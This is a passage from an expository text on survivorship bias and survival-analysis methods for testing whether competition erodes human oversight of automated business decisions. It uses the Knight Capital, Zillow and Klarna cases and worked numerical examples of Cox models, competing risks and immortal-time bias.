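Jerker Denrell showed in *Vicarious Learning, Undersampling of Failure, and the Myths of Management* (2003) that leaving failed firms out of a sample makes risky practices in particular look better than they are. Suppose that dropping human review makes profit less predictable without changing the average. Of 100 firms that drop it, 50 earn $2 million and 50 lose $2 million, while 100 firms that keep it all break even. If a loss of that size forces a firm to close, an observer a year later sees 50 firms without review, all making money, and 100 firms with review, all breaking even, so dropping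 review appears to raise average profit when it doesn't.

Denrell's argument also applies to managers, who learn by looking at the companies around them. Managers who saw only the 50 profitable firms might cut their own review teams. Oversight would then decline across the industry through adaptation, even though it had never been a competitive disadvantage.

### How to keep the failures in the sample

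The main remedy is to choose the firms before anyone knows what will happen to them. A researcher could draw a sample from a business register, an official list of companies, as it stood on January 1, 2020, and keep every sampled firm in the study whether or not it is still open in 2026. The measure of automation or oversight also has to date from the start of the period, because companies that have closed can't be surveyed later.

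The four-country survey already has some of what such a study needs. The German central bank draws its sample from the national business register, and Yotzov and colleagues match the British answers to a database of company accounts built on the full British register. If the researchers checked in 2029 which of the firms surveyed in January 2026 had closed, they could begin a survival study. They would still need to add a question about oversight and obtain accurate closure dates, since errors in timing also create biases.

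Acquisitions need a separate code from closures. In the example above, suppose that 20 of the 30 automating firms that disappeared had been bought, and that their sales held steady under the new owners. Average growth in the automating group would then be −4.4% instead of −24.4%. If all ten exits in the other group were true closures, the automating firms would have the higher average growth.

Some firms will be impossible to trace, so a careful researcher reports results under the best and worst assumptions about them. Suppose a study follows 100 automating firms and 100 others. If 22 of the automating firms are confirmed closed and 8 can't be traced, their closure rate is between 22% and 30%. If 6 of the other firms closed and 4 can't be traced, their rate is between 6% and 10%. The automating firms' rate is then at least 12 percentage points higher, whatever happened to the missing firms.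 But if only 8 automating firms were confirmed closed and 22 were missing, the difference could be anywhere from −2 to +24 points, and the data would not show which group closed more often.

Bounds are harder to set for growth than for closure. A missing firm either closed or didn't, but one that moved abroad might have grown tenfold, so the researcher has to assume some maximum growth.

### Knight Capital

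Company histories cover fewer firms than surveys but can include details about human checks that surveys omit. Knight Capital, an American stockbroker, handled about 10% of all trading in US-listed shares in 2011 and 2012. On August 1, 2012, its software made unintended trades for 45 minutes, and the firm lost more than $460 million. The fullest account is *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), an order by the US markets regulator, the Securities and Exchange Commission. Knight agreed to the order without admitting or denying its findings.

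Knight's automated router split each customer's order into smaller ones and sent those to the market. In late July, a technician installed new code on seven of the router's eight servers but missed the eighth, which still held a function Knight had stopped using in 2003. In 2005, Knight had moved the counter that stopped this function once an order was complete, and had not retested the function. The new code reused the switch that had once turned the function on. When the market opened, the eighth server began sending orders and did not stop when they were complete, turning 212 customer orders into 4 million trades.

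No second technician reviewed the installation, and no written procedure at Knight required one to. The SEC concluded that a simple double-check could have prevented the event. If each check cost $500 in staff time, checking every installation would break even by preventing one loss of this size in 920,000 installations.

Knight's other human checks did not work. Before the market opened, its system sent staff 97 e-mails describing the error. Nobody acted on them, because Knight had not designed them as alerts and staff did not generally read them. Senior employees noticed the positions building up at the opening, but the monitoring screen did not display the firm's limits and fell behind when trading was heavy. Technicians then tried to fix the problem by removing the new code from the seven servers where it worked, which set off the old function on those servers too.

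Knight was losing about $10 million a minute, so people had little time to diagnose the problem. The SEC also faulted the firm for lacking an automatic control that would halt trading once it exceeded a set amount of capital. The case is therefore good evidence for checking automated systems before they run, but it does little to show that people can supervise them at full speed.

Knight had written supervisory procedures and periodic reviews, and in March 2012 its chief executive signed a certification on its trading controls. None of the reviews covered the possibility that the router itself might malfunction. A survey of Knight's executives that July would probably have recorded the firm as well supervised.

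The losses pushed Knight to the edge of bankruptcy, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Knight Capital's massive trading error results in $12-million SEC fine* (2013). In July 2013 its parent company merged with another trading firm, GETCO, to form KCG Holdings, and the brokerage continued operating as a subsidiary. A study would therefore record an exit in 2013 if it tracked the parent company, but not if it tracked the brokerage.

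### Zillow

Zillow, the most visited property website in the United States, began buying homes in 2018 to renovate and resell. Algorithms estimated what each house was worth and what it would later sell for. In November 2021, the company announced that it would shut down the business, Zillow Offers, and cut about a quarter of its workforce (Zillow Group, 2021). It wrote down the value of its homes by $304 million for a single quarter because it had paid more for them than it now expected to get back. It had bought 9,680 homes that quarter and sold only 3,032 (Michigan Public, 2021).

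Zillow blamed the difficulty of forecasting house prices. Shareholders who sued the company gave a different explanation, which the U.S. District Court for the Western District of Washington summarized in *Jaeger v. Zillow Group, Inc.* (2022). The court had to treat their allegations as true at that stage, so its summary is not a finding of fact. The shareholders alleged that a pricing expert originally adjusted the algorithm's estimate before Zillow made an offer, but that in February 2021 Zillow began using the unadjusted estimate as its initial offer in some markets.

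The shareholders' main complaint is that managers raised the algorithm's offers, not that Zillow removed a human check. Zillow was behind on its targets for buying homes, and in mid-2021 it started a program called Project Ketchup to catch up. Under the program, managers allegedly raised offers by as much as 7% above the algorithm's price, or $28,000 on a $400,000 house, according to a 2024 court order that Zillow Group (2026) reproduced in a filing to the US Supreme Court. Purchases more than doubled in a quarter. Zillow argued on appeal that it did not reveal these manual increases until after it had announced the closure, which implies that it made them.

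The Zillow case can therefore support opposite conclusions about oversight. Zillow had too little human review if the algorithm was wrong and the missing experts would have caught the error, but human intervention did the damage if the algorithm's prices were roughly right and managers raised them too far. The managers were also pursuing a sales target, so they are unusual examples of reviewers. According to the complaint, they raised offers above the analysts' prices as well as the algorithm's, so even experts who judged a house correctly could not have kept the offer down.

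Zillow closed its home-buying business, Zillow Offers, but the company survived. Its websites and advertising made a pre-tax profit of $130 million in the quarter when the home-buying segment lost $422 million. Zillow Offers had brought in about two-thirds of the company's revenue, so Zillow would count as a success in a study of closures but as a collapse in a study of revenue growth. A dataset would have to follow product lines separately to record what happened.

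Opendoor, Zillow's larger rival in algorithmic home buying, bought 15,181 homes in the quarter that ended Zillow's venture, 79% more than in the previous quarter (RISMedia, 2021). Algorithmic home buying was evidently not bound to fail that autumn, though one quarter of growth is weak evidence about long-term survival. The comparison would be much more useful if anyone had measured how closely people at each company checked the offers.

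### Klarna

Klarna, a Swedish payments company, appears in stories about AI replacing workers and in stories about companies regretting it. In February 2024, it announced that a chatbot built with OpenAI was handling two-thirds of its customer service chats and doing the work of 700 full-time employees. It expected the chatbot to add $40 million to profit (Fortune, 2024). In May 2025, its chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, said that too much attention to cost had led to "lower quality" and that Klarna would invest in human support (Fortune, 2025).

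Klarna's return to human service was smaller than it sounded. The company had never stopped using human agents and still outsourced work to a few thousand of them (PYMNTS, *Klarna Focuses on Human-Powered Customer Service*). The new program began as a pilot with two agents, and Klarna called it an addition, not a reversal (City A.M., *Klarna's AI push takes centre stage ahead of IPO*). By November 2025, Siemiatkowski was saying the chatbot did the work of 853 agents and had saved $60 million (GPA, *Klarna claims AI agent can do the work of 853 employees*, 2025).

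The saving is hard to see in Klarna's accounts. Spending on customer service and operations fell from $287 million in 2022 to $240 million in 2023 and $203 million in 2024. As Fintech Takes points out, the chatbot launched only in February 2024, so it can't explain the first and larger drop. Klarna reported spending $53 million on the same item in the third quarter of 2025, up from $44 million a year earlier. The company might have spent even more without the chatbot, but in that case the $60 million saving depends on an estimate of what it would have spent.

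Klarna's case is mainly about automation, because the agents whom the chatbot replaced had been answering customers, not checking a machine's answers. Losing them could still weaken oversight, since a customer who gets a wrong answer needs somebody with the power to correct it. Siemiatkowski promised that customers would always be able to reach a human. A comparison with other companies would need to show how often those humans correct the chatbot's mistakes, which the figures of 700 and 853 don't measure.

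Klarna and the product line both survived. Retail-News' *Payment* (2026) reported that Klarna's revenue grew by 12% in the third quarter of 2026 and that its net loss shrank. If Klarna did automate too much and then correct itself, it is an example of adaptation that data on closures would not record.

### What a single company can prove

A company history can establish that a mechanism exists. The Knight case shows that a missing human check can threaten a large firm. Klarna shows that a company can add human staff after automating and stay in business, which counts against any version of the claim in which automation is never reversed. Histories also help researchers decide what to measure. A survey writer who knew the Knight case would ask whether a second person checks new code and whether anyone reads the error messages.

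A history can't establish how often the mechanism operates. Suppose a researcher collects ten famous software disasters and finds that nine happened at firms with no second check on new code. If 90% of all firms have no second check, nine is the number to expect even if the check makes no difference. If only half of firms lack one, the same result would mean that disasters are nine times as common without the check. Telling these cases apart requires data on firms that had no disaster, which the collection doesn't include.

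The $500 calculation for Knight has the same weakness. It uses the loss from one of the worst trading errors on record and doesn't measure how often installations go wrong at ordinary firms.

Failures become famous when they are sudden and well documented. The public knows about Knight's 97 e-mails because the firm broke a rule, which gave the SEC grounds to investigate. Zillow had shareholders who could sue. A private lender that slowly lost customers because its software refused good applicants would probably leave no such record, and its owners might never learn the reason.

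Successes become well known when somebody gains from announcing them. Klarna promoted its chatbot while preparing to sell shares to the public, and City A.M. called the AI story a boon for the sale. Successful human review gets less publicity. If a technician at one of Knight's competitors had spotted a server without the new code, the competitor would have had no loss to report and little reason to mention the discovery. Firms that skip the check and suffer no loss have even less reason to say so.

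Researchers can keep the detail of a company history and avoid this bias by choosing companies before looking up what happened to them. They could draw 30 firms at random from those that installed similar software in the same year, and write the history of each, even if it was uneventful. But if none of the 30 had a disaster, the researchers could be 95% confident only that fewer than about one in ten such firms have one. To show with the same confidence that the rate is below one in a thousand, they would need about 3,000 firms without a disaster.

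## Survival analysis: following firms until they close

Most firms in a study are still open when it ends, so the researcher never learns how long they will last. Survival analysis is a set of methods for such data. It uses both the dates when firms closed and the fact that other firms had not yet closed. Medical researchers use it to study how long patients live, and economists apply it to companies.

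### Hazards, survival curves and censoring

If the hazard is 5% a year, 5% of the remaining firms close each year. So 95% survive the first year, 95% of those survive the second, and after five years 0.95⁵ = 77% are still open. The survival curve plots this surviving share over time.

A firm's hazard of closing usually changes as it ages. In *Economies before Scale*, Jin and McElheran (2018) tracked more than 26,000 American factories a year from 2006 to 2014. In an average year, 3.33% of factories five years old or younger closed, compared with 1.35% of older ones.

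Statisticians call a firm censored if it is still open when the researcher stops following it. Suppose a study covers 100 new lenders. Half opened two years before the study ends and half one year before. Five lenders in each half close in their first year, and nine of the older ones close in their second. At the end, 81 of the 100 are open, but 81% is too high as a two-year survival rate because 45 of those lenders have had only one year to close. The Kaplan-Meier method estimates each year's survival rate from the firms at risk in that year, then multiplies the yearly rates. Here, 90 of 100 lenders survived the first year and 36 of 45 survived the second, so the two-year survival rate is 0.90 × 0.80 = 72%.

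Survival analysis handles censored firms correctly only if they face the same future risk of closing as the firms the researcher can still follow. *Introduction to the Analysis of Survival Data* (Austin, Lee and Fine, 2016) describes this assumption as central to conventional methods. The assumption is reasonable for firms censored because the study ended. It fails if lenders in trouble stop filing accounts a year before they close and the researcher treats them as censored when the filings stop.

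Slow paperwork can cause a similar problem. Grazzi, Piccardo and Vergari (2021), in *Turmoil over the crisis*, studied nearly all limited liability companies in Italian manufacturing, trade and services from 2010 to 2014. Closing a company formally can take years in Italy. They counted only firms that had finished the process and dated each exit to the year it began, which left out closures still under way. As a result, the recorded rate of involuntary closure in manufacturing fell from 2.7% in 2012 to 1.5% in 2013 and 1.1% in 2014. If Italian firms had adopted new software in those last two years, a careless analyst could have credited it with cutting closures by more than half. The simplest remedy is to end the study period a few years before the records end.

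### The Cox model

Researchers who want to know how automation and oversight affect closure need to compare firms that also differ in size, age and industry. The usual tool is the Cox model, named after the statistician David Cox. For this question it could be

*h*(*t*) = *h*₀(*t*) · exp(β₁*A* + β₂*O* + β₃*A* × *O* + controls)

Here *h*(*t*) is a firm's hazard at time *t*, *A* is its automation degree and *O* is its effective oversight. The baseline hazard *h*₀(*t*) is the hazard of a firm for which everything in the brackets is zero. The controls are traits such as size and industry.

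Researchers usually report the results as hazard ratios. A ratio of 1 means no difference, and a ratio of 0.8 means that one group's hazard is a fifth lower than the other's. Jin and McElheran found a ratio of about 1.26 for young factories that owned unusually large amounts of computer equipment for their industry. At a closure rate of about 3.3% a year, an increase of that size would bring it to about 4.2%. (Owning computers is a poor measure of the automation degree, and it doesn't measure oversight at all.)

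The model can estimate the ratio without knowing the baseline hazard. Whenever a firm closes, the model compares it with all the firms that were open at that moment. Suppose 50 firms with reviewers and 50 without are open when one of the 100 closes. If reviewers cut the hazard by a fifth, the chance that the closing firm has reviewers is

(50 × 0.8) ÷ (50 × 0.8 + 50) = 44%

If reviewers make no difference, the chance is 50%. A computer finds the values of β that make the actual sequence of closures in the data most likely.

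If *t* is the calendar date, a recession that doubles every firm's hazard doubles the top and bottom of this fraction, so its effect cancels out. If *t* is the firm's age, the model compares each closing firm with others of the same age, so the researcher has to control for the calendar year.

Many business registers record only the year a firm closed. Researchers can then use a closely related model to estimate the chance that a firm closes in a given year, as Mohnen (2013) did for more than 100,000 Chinese firms founded between 2000 and 2006.

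### Which coefficients test the claim

The claim that competition removes human oversight depends on β₂ and β₃. A one-unit rise in *O* changes the logarithm of the hazard by β₂ + β₃*A* in a firm with automation degree *A*. Oversight raises the risk of closing if this sum is positive at the levels of automation common in the industry, and lowers it if the sum is negative. Evidence that oversight makes no difference would be an estimate close to zero with a margin of error narrow enough to exclude any large effect.

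A positive β₃ means that oversight becomes more of a handicap, or less of a protection, as firms automate more. β₂ is the effect of oversight when *A* is zero. That makes little sense if *A* is the raw automation degree, because a firm without automated decisions has none to review. Measuring *A* as the distance from the average firm's degree of automation avoids this problem. Suppose the average firm automates 50% of its decisions, β₂ is −0.10 and β₃ is +0.40. A standard increase in oversight then lowers the hazard by about 10% at the average firm. At a firm that automates 95% of its decisions, the combined effect is −0.10 + 0.40 × 0.45 = +0.08, so the same increase raises the hazard by about 8%.

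Testing the fourth hypothesis, that the effect of oversight depends on how capable the AI is, also requires a measure of capability, because two firms can each automate 95% of their decisions, one with an excellent system and the other with a bad one. A researcher would have to let the effect of oversight vary with the error rate of each firm's system, or estimate that effect separately for successive generations of AI.

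*Trade, Technology, and Plant Performance* (Jensen and Musick, 1996) estimated a coefficient like β₃ using data on whether about 10,000 American factories survived from 1987 to 1992. For a factory of median size, using many advanced technologies was associated with a survival rate about 8 percentage points higher, and exporting with one about 9 points higher. Doing both was associated with a rate about 15 points higher, slightly less than the sum of the two. With a measure of oversight in place of exporting, the same design could show whether automation is more strongly associated with survival in firms that have more oversight. Jensen and Musick recorded only whether each factory lasted five years, so they counted a closure in the first year the same as one in the fifth, whereas a hazard model would account for the timing.

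The coefficient β₁ says nothing about oversight. But a study that leaves *O* out doesn't estimate β₁ either. It estimates a mixture, roughly

β₁ + β₂ × *d*

where *d* is the difference in oversight that typically goes with a one-unit difference in automation. Take *d* = −0.6, as in the earlier example where heavily automated firms had less oversight, and ignore β₃ for simplicity. Three quite different industries would then give the same result:

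| Industry | β₁ (automation) | β₂ (oversight) | Estimate without *O* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oversight is a handicap | 0 | +0.20 | −0.12 |
| Oversight makes no difference | −0.12 | 0 | −0.12 |
| Oversight protects firms | −0.24 | −0.20 | −0.12 |

In all three industries, the researcher would find that a standard increase in automation goes with about an 11% lower hazard of closing. More data would make that estimate more precise but would not show which of the three industries the researcher was studying.

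Dumas and Stensrud (2025), in *How hazard ratios can mislead and why it matters in practice*, show that leaving out a risk factor can change a hazard ratio even when the factor is equally common in both groups at the start. Hazard ratios from studies that control for different factors are therefore not strictly comparable.

### Bankruptcy and acquisition

A firm that a rival has bought can no longer go bankrupt as an independent company, so bankruptcy and acquisition are competing outcomes. Suppose that each year 4% of automating firms go bankrupt and rivals buy another 6%, while 4% of other firms go bankrupt and rivals buy another 1%. Automating firms are then no more likely than others to go bankrupt in a given year, but rivals are six times as likely to buy them. Counting every exit as a failure would give annual hazards of 10% and 5%, making it appear that automation doubles the risk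 of failure.

The remedy is to estimate a separate hazard for each outcome. The researcher censors a firm on the day of its sale in the bankruptcy model, and on the day it goes bankrupt in the acquisition model.

The share of firms that will ever go bankrupt depends on the hazard of being bought as well as the hazard of bankruptcy. Over ten years, about 26% of the automating firms in this example go bankrupt, compared with 32% of the others, because rivals buy so many automating firms first. A Kaplan-Meier estimate that treated the sales as censoring would put both shares at about 34%, which is the share that would go bankrupt if no firm were ever bought and the yearly risk of bankruptcy stayed the same. Austin and colleagues found the same kind of error in patients hospitalized with heart failure. They estimated the risk of dying from cardiovascular disease within five years at 43.0% when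 they ignored other causes of death and 36.8% when they accounted for them.

Another method, the Fine-Gray model, continues to count sold firms as at risk of bankruptcy so that it can predict how many firms will eventually fail. In the example, it would make automation appear to protect firms against bankruptcy. In the heart failure data, Austin and colleagues found that cancer was associated with a Fine-Gray ratio of 0.82 for cardiac death, which makes cancer look protective. Among patients who were still alive, the ratio was 0.96, which they treat as no association. They recommend separate hazards for studying causes and the Fine-Gray model for predicting outcomes. Statistical Horizons, a statistics training company, argues that the Fine-Gray model is not valid for causal questions at all. Whether oversight makes firms fail is a causal question, so separate hazards are the better choice.

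In the Italian data, Grazzi and colleagues found that more productive firms were less likely to close involuntarily but more likely to be bought, so it matters which outcome a study counts. In manufacturing and trade, firms bought by rivals had tended to be less profitable than firms that carried on, even though they were more productive, so some of these sales may have been rescues. If failing firms usually find a buyer, the bankruptcy hazard will look low even if they are badly run. A careful study would therefore also check how firms performed before they were sold.

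Jin and McElheran avoided part of this problem by studying factories instead of companies. In their data, a factory counts as closed only when it stops operating, not when it changes owners. This measures whether a factory lasts, but not whether a company stays independent.

### Firms that automate after the study begins

A firm that automates in its fourth year must have survived the first three. If a researcher labels it "automated" from the start, those three years, which epidemiologists call immortal time, wrongly count as evidence that automation helps firms survive.

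Suppose 1,000 firms open on the same day, 10% of the remaining firms close each year, and automation has no effect. After three years 729 are left, and half of them automate. After six years, 73% of the firms that automated are still open, compared with 42% of the firms that never did. The two groups' yearly closure rates appear to be 4.7% and 14.2%. The second group looks worse because it includes all 271 firms that closed before anyone automated.

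To remove the error, the researcher enters automation as a time-varying variable, which is 0 for each firm until the day it automates and 1 afterwards. All the closures in the first three years are then counted against firms that had not automated. The estimated closure rate is 10% both before and after automation, which is correct.

*Illustrating the structures of bias from immortal time using directed acyclic graphs* (Yang, Burgess and Schooling, 2025) uses the example of whether winning a Nobel Prize prolongs life. A scientist has to live long enough to win, so a comparison that starts when the discovery is published favors the winners. Measuring winners' survival from the day of the award doesn't fully solve the problem, because scientists who live long enough to win may differ from those who don't. Similarly, time-varying coding puts each of a firm's years in the right group, but a firm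 that can afford new software in its fourth year may already have been healthier than its rivals.

The model must also let oversight vary over time, which can bias the results if failing firms cut oversight shortly before they close. A lender running out of cash, for example, may dismiss its reviewers in June and close in October. The model would then attribute the closure to the lack of oversight, even though the firm was already going to close. Using each firm's oversight from a year or two earlier reduces this error, but it also makes the study slower to detect real harm from a sudden cut.

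*The hazard of using the Poisson model* describes one simpler alternative to time-varying coding, landmark analysis, in which the researcher picks a date, keeps only the firms open then, and groups them by what they had done by that point. For example, a researcher might classify firms by their automation on January 1, 2024, and count only later closures. This is easy to explain, but it discards every earlier closure. Yang and colleagues warn that it can introduce another bias if automation affected which firms survived until the chosen date.

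### Firms first observed late

Some firms enter a database only years after they were founded, perhaps because it leaves out small companies. The years before they enter are also immortal time, because a firm that closed before it was large enough would never have been included.

Suppose that 10% of the firms still open close in each of their first five years, and 4% close in each year after that. About 52% will have closed by age ten. Now suppose a database adds firms at age five, and the researcher counts them as at risk from birth. No closures appear in the first five years, and only about 18% of the firms seem to have closed by age ten. If the automating firms in a study came from this database and the other firms came from a register that lists companies from birth, then even if automation had no effect on survival, it would appear to prevent about two-thirds of closures.

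These firms have to enter the data late. When a three-year-old firm closes, the model should compare it only with firms that were already under observation at age three. A firm first observed at age five joins the comparisons from that age on.

Late entry corrects the count of years at risk, but it doesn't remove survivorship bias, because only firms that lasted long enough can enter.

Jensen and Musick's study has a mild version of the problem. Their records of factory performance start in 1987, but the survey of which technologies each factory used took place in 1988. A factory that closed in between could not have answered the survey, so closures could appear in the data for little more than four of the five years studied.

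### How many closures a study needs

Firms that stay open add little to the precision of a hazard ratio, so the size of a survival study depends mainly on how many closures it observes. The number it needs is

closures ≈ (1.96 + 0.84)² ÷ [*p*(1 − *p*)(ln *HR*)²]

where *p* is the share of firms in one of the two groups and *HR* is the hazard ratio that the study should be able to detect. The 1.96 corresponds to the conventional 5% significance level, and the 0.84 gives the study an 80% chance of detecting the effect if it exists.

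With equal groups and a hazard ratio of 0.8, the formula gives about 630 closures. If 5% of firms close each year, about 23% close within five years, so the study needs about 2,800 firms. Detecting a hazard ratio of 0.9 takes about 2,800 closures, or roughly 12,500 firms. Unequal groups also raise the number of closures needed. If only a tenth of firms have strict oversight, detecting a ratio of 0.8 takes about 1,750 closures instead of 630.

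Analyzing each type of exit separately requires an even larger sample, because only exits of that type count as events. In the Italian data, about 2.4% of firms closed involuntarily each year and rivals acquired about 0.4%. At those rates, a five-year study would need about 5,500 firms to detect a hazard ratio of 0.8 for involuntary closure and about 32,000 to detect the same ratio for acquisition.

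β₃ is harder to estimate than β₂. To test whether oversight has a different effect in heavily and lightly automated firms, the researcher has to compare four groups instead of two. If the closures are spread evenly over the four, detecting a difference of the same size takes four times as many, or about 2,500. All these figures assume that the researcher measures oversight accurately, which few studies can do.

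A study can test the claim without detecting every small effect. If strict oversight raised the hazard of closure by a tenth, from 5% to 5.5% a year, the study would need about 3,450 closures to detect the increase, but an effect that small would barely change an industry in a decade. If strict oversight doubled the hazard, about 65 closures would be enough. If it made no difference, 630 closures would give the study an 80% chance of ruling out an increase of 25% or more.

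### When hazards cross

The basic Cox model assumes that the hazard ratio stays the same throughout the study. That would be wrong if firms without oversight saved money at first and lost money to uncorrected errors later. For example, 5% of firms with oversight might close each year, while firms without it close at a rate of 4% a year for the first three years and 8% a year after that.

| End of year | Still open, with oversight | Still open, without oversight |
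|---|---|---|
| 3 | 86% | 88% |
| 4 | 81% | 81% |
| 6 | 74% | 69% |

A three-year study would wrongly suggest that oversight is a handicap, and a larger sample would only make the researcher more confident in that result. With about 4,900 firms, the study would include the 630 closures it needs and would probably find a statistically significant effect in the wrong direction. Short follow-up is a major problem for research on recent AI. ChatGPT came out in November 2022, so even a study that began that day would have only about four years of data by now, and at four years the two groups in this example look the same.

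Medical trials have produced reversals like this. The ASCO Post, a newspaper for cancer specialists, reported on a trial that compared estrogen plus progestin with a placebo in women. The hazard ratio for invasive breast cancer was 1.24 over the whole treatment period, but it was 0.71 in the first two years, 1.36 in the next two and 1.65 in the two after that. The early figure could have been due to chance, but a two-year trial would still have suggested a benefit.

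Even in a study long enough to capture a reversal, an average hazard ratio can hide it. In the example, the hazard ratio for firms without oversight is 0.8 for three years and 1.6 afterwards. A Cox model that assumed one constant ratio over six years would give about 1.2, which describes neither period. Researchers can estimate a separate ratio for each period. Dumas and Stensrud prefer to compare the share of each group that survives to particular dates, which is easier to interpret. A hazard ratio of 0.8 adds about four percentage points to five-year survival if 5% of firms close each year, but only about one point if 1.35% close each year, as the older American factories did.

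A crossing can also be spurious. Hernán argued in an influential 2010 commentary that hidden differences in vulnerability can make a harmful treatment look protective later on. *Revisiting the hazards of hazard ratios through simulations and case studies* (Abrahamowicz, Beauchamp and colleagues, 2025) re-examines that commentary. Suppose half of all firms are fragile and half are sturdy. With reviewers, 30% of fragile firms and 2% of sturdy ones close each year. Dropping the reviewers cuts both rates by a fifth every year, to 24% and 1.6%. In the first year, the hazard ratio for firms without reviewers is 0.8. By the seventh year it is about 1.05, so dropping reviewers appears to have become dangerous. The ratio rises because more of the fragile firms without reviewers have survived, and they push up that group's closure rate.

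The survival curves help to tell the two cases apart. *Statistical Inference Methods for Two Crossing Survival Curves* quotes a result that if two survival curves cross, the hazards must have crossed, but hazards can cross while the curves don't. In the example with fragile firms, the group without reviewers stays ahead throughout, with 46% still open after ten years compared with 42% of the others. In the six-year example, the curves cross. If both groups began with the same mix of fragile and sturdy firms, the mix alone could not have caused the crossing, so the effect of going without oversight must really have changed.

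## What survival studies of automating firms have found

Economists have compared the closure rates of more and less automated businesses since the 1990s, and in most of these comparisons the more automated ones closed less often. None of the studies described here measured oversight, so their estimates combine the effects of automation and oversight.

### American factories from 1987 to 2014

Doms, Dunne and Roberts (1995), in *The role of technology use in the survival and growth of manufacturing plants*, modeled whether factories survived and how fast the survivors grew. According to Jensen and Musick, who built on this work, factories that used advanced technologies intensively were more likely to survive, and the survivors among them added workers faster than their competitors.

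Jensen and Musick used a 1988 government survey that asked factories in five industries, from metal products to instruments, which advanced technologies they used, including industrial robots and computer-aided design. They called a factory high-tech if it used more of these technologies than the median factory of its size. A factory with 90 workers needed two to qualify, while one with 600 needed nine. The table gives the share of factories that closed between 1987 and 1992.

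| Workers | Non-exporters, low-tech | Non-exporters, high-tech | Exporters, low-tech | Exporters, high-tech |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–99 | 31% | 22% | 20% | 14% |
| 100–249 | 28% | 16% | 16% | 11% |
| 250–499 | 23% | 17% | 13% | 10% |
| 500 or more | 19% | 8% | 9% | 7% |

On average, 29% of the low-tech non-exporters closed, so the 8-point advantage of high-tech factories mentioned in the previous section means their closure rate was more than a quarter lower.

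High-tech factories closed less often in every group, but the gap was 11 points among the largest non-exporters and only 2 points among the largest exporters. Perhaps exporters had less to gain from technology because few of them were in danger of closing. Or perhaps technology and exporting are both signs of good management, so an exporter's use of robots is little further evidence that it is well run.

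There is some evidence that well-run businesses automate more. Jensen and Musick cite a study in which factories with advanced technologies were more productive than others, but factories that increased their use of technology did not become more productive as a result. It concluded that technology probably helps, but that better factories are also more likely to adopt it. Koch, Manuylov and Smolka (2021) likewise found that Spanish manufacturing firms that were already performing better were more likely to buy robots between 1990 and 2016. Jensen and Musick write that their own results imply no clear causality.

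A count of technologies also treats a robot and a computer network as equal, but Jin and McElheran found opposite results for two types of technology. Young factories that owned a lot of computer equipment closed more often, as the previous section reported. Young factories in the top quarter of their industry for spending on IT services had a hazard of closing about 18% lower than other young factories. IT services include cloud computing, which means renting processing power, storage and software over the internet.

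Among older factories, the hazard of closing was 15% lower for those with large amounts of their own equipment and 27% lower for those that spent heavily on IT services. But older factories rarely close, so heavy spending on services was associated with only about 0.4 fewer closures a year per 100 older factories, compared with about 0.6 fewer per 100 young ones.

Jin and McElheran's explanation is that a young factory does not yet know what computing it will need. If it buys the wrong equipment, it can't recover the money, whereas it can cancel a rented service. An older factory knows its needs and can buy equipment to suit them. The explanation is plausible, but the services category also includes IT consulting. In addition, a factory that expects to close has little reason to sign up for new services, which would make services look protective even if they had no effect on survival.

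### Robots, 3D printing and AI since 2007

Few sources record which firms have adopted newer technologies such as advanced robots, 3D printing and internet-connected sensors, so studies often have to guess. In *Restructuring and layoffs in the Industry 4.0 era*, Lamperti, Lavoratori and Castellani (2025) studied 1,888 manufacturers in 19 European countries between 2013 and 2020. They estimated each firm's exposure to these technologies by multiplying the stock of such equipment that its industry had imported by the firm's own physical capital per worker, both in logarithms. They reasoned that a capital-intensive firm in an industry with many robots has probably bought some.

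Lamperti and colleagues combined these estimates with news reports of 728 large restructurings, in which firms closed a site (125 cases), cut jobs (545) or moved work abroad (58). They used one model to estimate whether a firm restructured and another to estimate which of the three types it chose. More exposed firms restructured less often, and when they did restructure, they were less likely to close a site and more likely to cut jobs. Lamperti and colleagues describe the differences as small but robust.

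The result for closures is hard to interpret because exposure is the product of two quantities, the industry's stock of imported robots and printers and the firm's physical capital per worker. The model also includes each quantity separately, and those coefficients have the opposite sign. Added together, the published coefficients imply that for a restructuring firm with average capital per worker, a larger industry stock went with more closures relative to job cuts. The protective association comes from the firm's own capital, since firms with more physical capital per worker were less likely to choose closure over job cuts, especially in industries that had imported a lot of the new equipment. That could be an effect of automation, but physical capital also includes ordinary buildings and machines.

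Lamperti and colleagues suggest that automated firms avoid closing partly because they would lose what they had spent on specialized machines and training. If so, an owner might keep an automated factory open longer than an ordinary one that was losing just as much money. Automation would then raise the survival rate without making firms more competitive, and a researcher could mistake owners' reluctance to close for a competitive advantage.

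The sample also leaves out small closures, because the restructuring database covers only events that affect at least 100 jobs, or at least a tenth of the workforce at sites with more than 250 people. Only a few of the 125 closures ended the whole firm.

On AI, *Forecasting financial distress in dynamic environments* (Rech, Musa and colleagues, 2025) covers Chinese listed companies from 2007 to 2023, excluding finance, software and research firms. Of its 33,097 yearly observations, 1,041 were of distressed firms. A firm counted as distressed if the stock market regulator had given it a "special treatment" label. The label usually follows two consecutive years of losses, and firms that have it are still open.

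The study measured AI adoption by counting AI-related terms in annual reports and by counting AI patents. It then trained six forecasting methods to predict distress two years ahead, with and without the AI measures, and tested them on 2023. The forecasts relied mostly on ordinary financial ratios. Of the 51 firms that were distressed that year, adding the AI measures changed the average number correctly identified by between −0.5 and +2.4, depending on the method.

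Firms that mentioned AI often across the whole annual report had a lower predicted risk of distress, but frequent mentions in the section where managers discuss the firm's performance raised the predicted risk, at least in models trained on the latest two years. One possible reason is that managers of struggling firms present AI as a way to recover. Chinese firms have also had political reasons to talk about AI since the government published a national plan for it in 2017, and Rech and colleagues warn that some may have adopted it only symbolically. Their study shows that AI measures slightly improve predictions of distress, which is useful to a bank, but it does not show that AI prevents or causes distress.

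Their data do contain a clue about how AI spreads. Almost none of the companies showed any AI activity between 2009 and 2014, but about half did by 2020 and 2021. Only about 3% of the yearly observations were of distressed firms, so failures could not have replaced half the companies in that time. Most of the change must have come from newly listed companies and from existing ones that took up AI, or at least began to write about it. A study of closures alone would have missed most of this change.

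### Investment funds run by algorithms

Investment funds are a closer comparison, because in some of them a program makes the decisions that a manager makes in others. *Survival of Commodity Trading Advisors* (Arnold, Kosowski and Zaffaroni, 2013) studied firms that trade futures for clients. Futures are contracts to buy or sell something at a set price on a later date. In a systematic fund, an algorithm chooses the trades using rules that researchers have tested on past data. In a discretionary fund, a manager chooses them, often with the help of models.

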